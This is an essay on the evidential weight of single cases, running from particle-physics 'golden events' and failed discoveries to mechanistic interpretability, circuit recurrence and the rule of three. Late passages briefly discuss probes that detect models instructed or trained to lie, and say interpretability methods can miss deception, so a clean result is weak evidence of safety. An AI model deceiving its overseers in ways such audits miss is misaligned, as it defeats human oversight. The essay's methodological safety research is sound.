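In the first row, the single event is slight evidence against the particle, because the group should have seen two events on average if the particle existed. A physicist who gave the particle odds of one to a thousand before seeing the photograph should afterward give it a probability of only about 0.4% if *b* is 0.1, but nearly 80% if *b* is 0.0001. A physicist who already expected the particle, as many expected the omega-minus, would be convinced by much weaker evidence.

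On Staley's account, the detail in a golden event matters because it makes *p* small. Suppose one photograph in a thousand contains a stray track with the right kind of kink, and three further measurements would each match the new particle by chance one time in a hundred. If these accidents are independent, all four occur together in one photograph in a billion. The three measurements therefore reduce the expected background in 100,000 photographs from 100 events to 0.0001, although the group still has only one event.

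But the group can't get a figure like one in a billion by counting. If it has scanned 100,000 photographs without seeing a false event, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 100,000, so *b* could still be as high as 3. To justify a lower rate, it has to reason from what it knows about particles and the chamber. When Anderson argued that a proton would have stopped much sooner than his particle did, he relied on a measured range, not a frequency of misleading photographs.

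The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of elimination separately from statistical arguments and calls it the "Sherlock Holmes strategy". For example, scientists ruled out faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and effects of the planet's surroundings to argue that electric discharges occurred in Saturn's rings. One can describe each step as assigning a very low probability to an alternative, and the encyclopedia allows for this by adding "and/or probabilistic" to Staley's word "statistical". The addition makes his claim easier to defend but less informative, since almost any argument from evidence is probabilistic in this sense.

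### Galison's side

Galison replied in *Reflections on Image and Logic* (1999), and his book and his answers to other reviewers provide material for a strong defence. He never denied that image physicists used statistics. He says in the book, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that statistics were "by no means necessary for most applications" in the image tradition, unlike in the logic tradition.

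Galison's claim is about what physicists at the time accepted as a demonstration. In his response to the reviewers, he says he wanted to capture how "particular routines of demonstration were canonised". Decades later, a philosopher can reconstruct Anderson's reasoning as an estimate of *b*, but that doesn't mean Anderson's readers made such an estimate or would have asked for one. Galison notes in *Abbild und Logik* that even when bubble-chamber physicists used statistics, they could claim an advantage over counter physicists, because anyone could go back and examine the pictures one by one.

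The 1973 photograph of a single electron gives some support to both sides. The Gargamelle group published it with an estimated background of about 0.03 events, as Staley's account would lead us to expect. But a background of 0.03 gives a 3% chance of at least one false event, so a single event is weak evidence by the standards of a counting experiment. Physicists looking for new particles as peaks in a graph were then using, or had recently used, a threshold of three standard deviations, which chance fluctuations reach at a given point in the graph only 0.27% of the time. If the picture persuaded as many physicists as Galison says, the published background can't be the whole reason.

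Physicists may have been persuaded for at least two other reasons. Theorists had predicted neutral currents, which made their existence more likely before anyone saw the picture, and the group also had candidate events of another kind. Both reasons fit Staley's account once we include prior expectations. Physicists may also have found the picture more convincing than they should have because they could see it. Galison's history can show that they were persuaded, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

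Part of the disagreement between the traditions may have been about the size of *b*. Image physicists had spent years learning what a chamber's faults look like on film, and could reasonably think that a clean photograph left almost no room for error. Logic physicists remembered striking pictures that nobody had repeated, and put the risk higher. If this is right, both groups were using the same rule with different numbers, and better information about the background should have brought them into agreement. Galison's position is right only if some of the difference remained even after they agreed on the number. His best evidence that it did is the physicists who switched traditions, such as Cline and Perl, because they wanted persuasive single events even from detectors whose users normally relied on counts.

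### The monopole of 1982

A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one magnetic pole, north or south. Dirac showed in 1931 that if monopoles exist, their magnetic charge must be a multiple of a fixed minimum. In the early 1980s Blas Cabrera, a physicist at Stanford, looked for them with a four-turn coil of superconducting wire about five centimetres across. A monopole passing through would permanently change the coil's current, and the size of the change would depend only on the particle's magnetic charge, not on its speed or mass. Physicists measure magnetic flux in superconductors in flux quanta, and a monopole with Dirac's minimum charge should add two for each turn of the coil, or eight in all.

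On 14 February 1982, while the laboratory was empty, the signal jumped by eight flux quanta, to within about 5%. Cabrera saw no other jump like it in 151 days of running. He published it as a candidate and did not claim a discovery. He thought power fluctuations, radio interference and other disturbances were unlikely causes. But rapping the apparatus with a screwdriver handle sometimes produced a jump most of the way to the expected size.

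Cabrera couldn't show that *b* was small. Suppose a fault in the apparatus caused one large jump every 151 days on average. A run of that length would then contain at least one false jump 63% of the time. Taking the size of the signal into account lowers *b* somewhat. If false jumps were equally likely to have any size up to ten quanta, only about 8% would fall within 5% of eight, so *b* would drop from 1 to 0.08. This is close to the second row of the table, and most physicists would have thought a monopole very unlikely to begin with.

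Cabrera's group and others then built larger detectors, some with several coils so that one monopole would have to register in more than one of them. By 1990 the largest searches had hundreds of times the exposure of the first detector and had found nothing. This makes it unlikely that Cabrera had detected a real monopole by luck. If the first detector should have detected 0.05 monopoles on average, a search with 300 times the exposure should have detected 15, and the chance of detecting none is *e*⁻¹⁵, or about three in ten million. The jump almost certainly had some other cause, which nobody has identified.

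Galison and Staley could both explain why this signal didn't become a golden event. On Galison's account, it lacked detail, since Cabrera had one number that agreed with a prediction, whereas the Brookhaven group had several masses, angles and distances from one photograph. On Staley's, it lacked a convincing estimate of the background. These explanations are closely related, because more detail would have been the quickest way to reduce the background. A simultaneous jump in a second coil, for example, would have excluded a fault in the first. The case still slightly favors Staley, because the event's critics were asking how often the apparatus might produce such a signal by itself, which is a question about *b*.

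### The pentaquark of 2003

Physicists can go wrong even when they calculate the background. Protons and neutrons each contain three quarks, and theorists had predicted a particle with four quarks and an antiquark, a pentaquark, at a mass of about 1,530 MeV. In 2003, Takashi Nakano and colleagues at the SPring-8 laboratory in Japan reported a peak at about 1,540 MeV. They had 36 events where they expected 17 from background. The excess of 19, divided by the square root of 17, is 4.6 standard deviations.

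About ten other experiments soon reported similar peaks. One was CLAS, at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia. When the CLAS group repeated its measurement with more than 30 times as much data, the peak was gone. Other large searches also found nothing, and physicists stopped believing in this particle. (In 2015, physicists at CERN found pentaquarks of a different, much heavier kind.)

The figure of 4.6 standard deviations made the Japanese result look stronger than it was. On a bell curve, chance would produce such an excess about once in 470,000 trials. But small counts don't follow a bell curve closely. If the average background is exactly 17, the chance of 36 or more events is about one in 25,000. The count of 36 was not in doubt, but the background was uncertain by about three events. With an average of 20, the chance rises to about one in 1,200, roughly 20 times higher.

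Physicists also look for peaks at many masses and in many graphs, so the formula for golden events applies again, with the number of places searched replacing the number of photographs. If they search 1,000 independent places, a threshold of three standard deviations gives an expected 2.7 false peaks and a 93% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold to four reduces the expected number to about 0.06 and the chance to about 6%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particle physicists made this change in the 1960s or later, after someone pointed out how many graphs they were plotting each year. Staley's *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* gives this "look elsewhere effect" as one justification for the stricter threshold of five that they have used since the mid-1990s.

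A high threshold protects only against chance. If chance were the only problem, a threshold of five standard deviations would limit false discoveries to about three in ten million. Staley points out that the record is much worse. In 2004 the H1 group, at a collider in Germany, announced another pentaquark at 6.2 standard deviations, and physicists later judged that an error too. He also cites an example from the historian Allan Franklin of an erroneous result at 20 standard deviations. Errors of this size must come from the analysis. The physicists had probably calculated the chance of a fluctuation correctly but assumed the wrong background.

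Cabrera had no good estimate of his background, while the pentaquark groups had precise estimates that were wrong or incomplete. Staley asks the right question about a single event, but his argument doesn't make the event weaker evidence than a count. A physicist who can rule out other explanations of a photograph may know more about the background than one who has fitted a smooth curve under a peak.

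### A background for explanations

We can ask Staley's question about an attribution graph, although neither Staley nor Galison was writing about neural networks. How often would researchers find an equally convincing graph if the model didn't use the mechanism it describes? Here a background event is a graph that convinces readers and passes the usual intervention tests but describes a mechanism the model didn't use.

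Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts. Suppose they had tried 100 prompts and found 25 convincing graphs. If each prompt had a 1% chance of producing a convincing but wrong graph, we should expect one of the 25 to be wrong. If the chance were 10%, we should expect ten. Nobody has measured this rate, so we can't tell which is closer. Each way of grouping the features also counts as an attempt. A researcher who tries five groupings on a single prompt, each with an independent 1% chance of producing a convincing mistake, has an almost 5% chance of getting at least one.

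Several controls could help estimate the rate:

- **Exchanged labels.** Researchers could take real graphs and exchange the labels of features in the same layer that have similar influence. They would mix these with untouched graphs and ask readers who don't know which are which to explain them, as Alvarez's colleagues did with simulated histograms. If readers found 3 of 60 altered graphs convincing, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%.
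- **Mismatched interventions.** Readers could also receive the graph for one prompt with the intervention results from a similar one. If they still thought the results confirmed the graph, their standard of confirmation would be too loose.
- **Known mechanisms.** Besides using the small transformers that others have built from known programs, researchers could train models on data that should leave only one route to the answer, and count how often a graph suggests a different one.

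Physicists used similar checks on Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which he made decades before LIGO. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber reported coincidences between two detectors in data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart, so no wave could have caused them. His critics also sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the data, but neither he nor they could find such pulses using his method. The first check revealed false alarms, and the second revealed missed signals. An annotation method for graphs needs both checks, because a method that never finds anything would pass the first.

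Each of the proposed controls has a weakness. Exchanging the labels measures how easily people find a story in a graph, not how often a wrong story would survive an intervention. Swaps with random features, which Birardi and Paulo have already tried, test the intervention but not the story. Networks with random weights are a useful background for probes, but they would be too easy a test here because they can't answer "Austin".

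Training a model to use a known mechanism is also harder than it sounds. Suppose researchers invent a country and train a model only on pairs of cities and provincial capitals, never mentioning the provinces. The model could still learn to group the cities that share a capital, and would then represent the provinces. Before counting a graph with a province in it as a false alarm, the researchers would have to give each capital only one city or test for the grouping separately.

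Researchers' own choices are another source of background. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron when the result agreed with their theory, but later experimenters agreed on a different value. Someone who regroups the features of the Dallas graph until "Texas" appears in the middle is in a similar position, because they already know it should be there.

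Physicists have developed two ways to limit this. One is to vary the selection rules and see whether the result changes. *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998) describes an experiment on how often a K meson decays into a positron and a neutrino. The physicists changed the required range of the particles and the rules for matching tracks, and the result stayed the same. Interpretability researchers could similarly vary the pruning threshold, the transcoder and the layer at which they intervene.

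Researchers can also fix the rules before looking at the result. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Staley's book *The Evidence for the Top Quark* (2004) explains why physicists object to "tuning on the signal", which means adjusting the selection after seeing the data. Nobody can accurately model what such a procedure would have done with different data, so nobody can work out how often it would have produced a false discovery. The same problem applies to a graph that someone has regrouped by hand until it made sense. Researchers could avoid it by settling the grouping rules on one set of prompts and using them unchanged on another.

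Even with a good estimate of the error rate, the formula 1 − *e*⁻ᵇ works only if the errors are independent. If each of 100 graphs has its own 1% risk of being wrong, we expect one wrong graph. The chance of at least one is 63%, and there will rarely be more than three. If instead there is a 1% chance that the transcoder misrepresents this whole kind of computation, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance that all 100 graphs are right and a 1% chance that all of them are wrong. Additional graphs from the same transcoder wouldn't reveal the mistake, so researchers would need a second method that is unlikely to share it.

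## Whether one case can stand for the rest

Estimating the background helps us decide whether to believe a single case, but not how much we can infer from it about others. For that we need the premise, which Galison compares to the ergodic theorem, that a full record of one event is as informative as partial records of many. On this premise, physicists can learn what all muon antineutrinos are like by observing one, and can learn everything about any lambda from partial records of a million.

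The ergodic theorem holds only if a single container of gas eventually passes through all the states found among many identical containers. Suppose a wall divides each container in two, and each holds one molecule, which starts on the left in half of them. If we watched one container forever, we would always see the molecule on the same side, but if we looked once at a thousand containers, we would find it on the left in about 500. A neural network would violate this condition in the same way if it handled some prompts by a route that it never used for others.

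### Identical particles and different prompts

One particle can plausibly stand for the rest because, as far as physicists know, all particles of one kind are identical. Every omega-minus has the same mass, so the Brookhaven group could measure one and infer the mass of the others.

Even so, the premise covers only properties that each particle has. Particles decay at random moments, so their average lifetime is a property of the class. If one particle lives for a time *t*, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.27*t* to 40*t*. The omega-minus in the 1964 photograph lived for 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, which gives an interval of 0.2 to 28 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Physicists had to collect more omega-minus decays to find that the average is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

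A network's connections are the same for every prompt, but its activations are not. Lambda particles are a class that exists in nature, whereas researchers decide which prompts belong to one task. Suppose a model answers half of the prompts in a task by one route and half by another. An attribution graph for one prompt would show only one route. Ablation results averaged over the whole task would show both routes at half strength, though no prompt uses both. Researchers therefore have to test whether one prompt can stand for the others.

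### Recurrence within a task

One way to test this is to find a circuit for each prompt and measure how much the circuits overlap. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, using five open models. For each prompt, they ranked the parts of the model by their estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as the circuit. The task circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of a task's prompt circuits. They then measured reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.

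Median reuse was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. The high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because disabling a task's own circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits did. In one model, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 were MLP layers. Much of the reuse therefore comes from parts that the model needs for almost any task. For neuron circuits, the same difference in accuracy was 29.4 percentage points, so they were far more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred. Features gave much the same result as neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

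Circuits for unrelated sentences also overlap. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that subgraphs with about 0.1% of a model's connections could reproduce its most likely next word on Wikipedia text. For two sentences picked at random, about half of the components that appeared in at least one subgraph appeared in both. If the two subgraphs are the same size, this means that each shares about two-thirds of its components with the other. To support a claim that a circuit recurs, two prompts from the same task should therefore share clearly more components than two random sentences do.

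Low overlap between circuits can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for rare and common words that overlapped little, but repeated searches with the same kind of word also produced different circuits. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most kinds of word recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized pairing after another. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

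Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each circuit on other variants of its task. They tested 136 pairs of variants, including the 21 for indirect object identification.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
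| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit may transfer in only one direction between two variants of a task because one variant needs everything the other needs and something more. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found a clear example in a transformer trained to edit strings. The circuit for writing a string twice also copied a string once with 90% accuracy, while the circuit for copying a string once scored 0% at writing one twice.

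The 43 pairs are about a third of the total, but this isn't a general rate of recurrence, because the researchers chose the variants and entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Within entity binding, one model's circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually with distance, so a researcher who tested only neighbouring positions could easily have thought the circuit was general.

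### Recurrence across phrasings, languages and models

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object identification task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the indirect object or the subject came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, according to the prompt's wording.

One of GPT-2 small's name mover heads appears in both groups but receives different information in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head looks for the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, but the signals themselves clearly differed, which a list of the heads alone would not have shown.

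They also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. In their account, an attention head finds geographic associations at the word "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence, with no separate step for Texas. Gemma may still have such a step. Their method doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to produce its output, and Birardi and Paulo were able to change Gemma's answers by swapping state features. This evidence had to come from experiments on Gemma, because the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku could not settle whether Gemma has a Texas step.

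Some mechanisms recur across very different phrasings. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. They looked for attention heads whose output, converted into words, names the task, such as "opposite" when the model has to give antonyms. On average over 17 tasks in a Llama model, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of these heads. The criterion was loose, since a head counted if one of its top ten words fitted the task on at least 10% of the prompts. These heads were more active on prompts the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some of the wrong answers. A mechanism can therefore be present on two prompts but determine the answer on only one.

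The evidence from different languages is similarly mixed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three pruned graphs.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models match a verb to its subject in 29 languages. They replaced each attention head's output with its output for a different subject, such as "he" instead of "I", and measured how far the verb ending changed to match. The models used similar heads for languages that mark the subject on the verb, and the heads they used for other languages were less similar to these. English marks only the third person singular, as in "she speaks", and its heads resembled the first group's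 more closely only in that case. This is good evidence that the heads are connected with the grammar and not just with the wording of the prompts, although all the prompts followed one fixed template.

To compare mechanisms across models, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five possibilities: the parts might do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. He tested training stage and position for heads that attend to the previous token, using four Pythia models, each in nine versions with different random starting values. In nearly all of them, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably. *Start Making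 Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that help with ambiguous words. Different versions of the smallest Pythia model learned to interpret these words on much the same schedule, but the important heads were in different layers.

Many of these studies include only prompts that the model answers correctly. That makes sense if the aim is to find out how the model succeeds, but the results then don't cover its failures, which can be common even on a simple task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small correctly answered 79.7% of its prompts for indirect object identification. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), most research up to then had also covered just three families of models: convolutional image networks, BERT-like models and GPT-like models.

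### Existence, frequency and absence

A researcher who has found a mechanism on one prompt might make any of three claims about it:

- **Existence:** the model uses this mechanism at least once.
- **Frequency:** the model uses it on a certain share of prompts of some kind.
- **Absence:** there are no exceptions. Either the model never answers such a prompt without the mechanism, or it never uses the mechanism at all.

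One sound case is enough to show that something occurs, and evidence about how often it recurs can't weaken that conclusion. If the Dallas graph and its interventions are right, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas as an intermediate step in answering that prompt, even if it never does so again.

A frequency claim needs a sample that represents the prompts in question, and an estimate of how often the method is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons why they found planning features in only about half of their poems: the model may not always plan, or their transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. Suppose the method finds planning in a fraction *t* of the poems where it occurs, and reports it by mistake in a fraction *f* of the others. If it reports planning in a fraction *o* of all the poems, the true share is

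*π* = (*o* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

If *o* is 0.5 and there are no false reports, the true share of planned poems is 62.5% when *t* is 0.8 and 100% when *t* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *t*, so the result is compatible with a model that plans every poem.

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues did use a random sample of 25 poems. They activated the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. This is the success rate of the intervention and does not show how often the model plans without it.

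Absence claims are the hardest to support, because a single exception refutes them. Li and Subramani's results show how much stricter they are than frequency claims. When the researchers kept only components that appeared in the circuit for all 1,000 prompts, average reuse fell to 38.5%.

### The rule of three

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on 300 varied prompts and it never fails. If it really fails on a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

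*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 prompts fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. With 30 prompts the limit is nearly 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit never reaches zero, so testing alone can't prove there are no exceptions. A failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million prompts.

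Physicists are confident that every omega-minus has the same mass because they have strong independent reasons to think that particles of one kind are identical. The Brookhaven group had only eight omega-minuses by 1968, and under this rule alone, eight matching cases would allow up to 31% of the others to differ. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory about prompts, so for them the rule is a more realistic guide to what a set of successful tests can show.

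The rule also assumes the tests are independent. Wang and colleagues built their prompts for GPT-2 small from 15 templates. If success depended only on the template, 300 prompts made from those templates would amount to 15 tests, and the failure rate for new templates could be as high as 18%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If all 300 prompts put the indirect object first, the limit doesn't apply to prompts that put it second, for which GPT-2 small uses different signals. It also doesn't apply to prompts chosen to cause errors, such as the ones with an extra mention of the correct name, which made GPT-2 small fail more often.

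A method may also miss a mechanism that the model does use, which weakens any claim that the model never uses it. If the method detects the mechanism only a quarter of the time, finding no cases in 300 prompts puts the upper limit on its frequency at about 4% instead of 1%. Even that limit is too low if the misses have a common cause. For example, a transcoder with no feature for deception could miss deception on all 300 prompts.

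Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that an investigation would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is still about 43%.

### The eight cases compared

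The table compares the three physics cases and the five interpretability cases. Some support more than one claim. For instance, the Berkeley group established that antiprotons exist and measured how rare they were in its beam. None of the eight cases supports a claim that something is absent.

| Case | Record | Selection and its timing | Manipulation | Estimate of error | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
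| Positron and omega-minus photographs | Particle tracks | People chose photographs after the exposure | Magnetic field; lead plate for the positron, particle beam for the omega-minus | Ruling out known alternatives; chance of unrelated tracks | Existence of each particle |
| Antiprotons of 1955 | Pulses from a row of counters | Magnets and circuits selected before recording; the group applied a veto afterward | Magnet settings, target position and beam energy | Accidental coincidences; counts at other mass settings | Existence of a negative particle with the proton's mass; its frequency in the beam |
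| W boson and gravitational wave | Electronic data on collisions; changes in arm length | For the W, a trigger during recording and software afterward; for the wave, software after recording | None of the source; the LIGO group shifted recorded times | Calculated background for the W; time shifts for the wave | Existence of the W and of one wave from merging black holes |
| Feature visualizations | Images that strongly activate one unit | Researchers chose the unit and the regularizer beforehand | The input image | People's predictions for real photographs, with and without the images | Existence of a pattern that activates the unit |
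| Dallas attribution graph | Active features and their influence on one prompt | Researchers pruned and grouped features after the run, and published successes | Groups of features | Predicted effects of interventions; no known rate of false graphs | Existence of a two-step path on this prompt |
| Lie-detecting probes | Activations with labels | Researchers chose examples and labels before training | The model's instructions or training, to make it lie | Error rates on test data | Frequency of correct detection on similar data |
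| Circuit for indirect object identification | Scores for two names over many prompts | Researchers chose templates beforehand and heads after experiments | Attention heads | Gap between circuit and model; later, random circuits | Existence of heads that matter for the task; their average effect on these templates |
| Attribution graphs in bulk | Features or neurons on many prompts | Researchers chose prompts beforehand; rules or language models grouped the parts afterward | Groups of features or neurons | Swaps with random features | Frequency of successful swaps on a few kinds of question |
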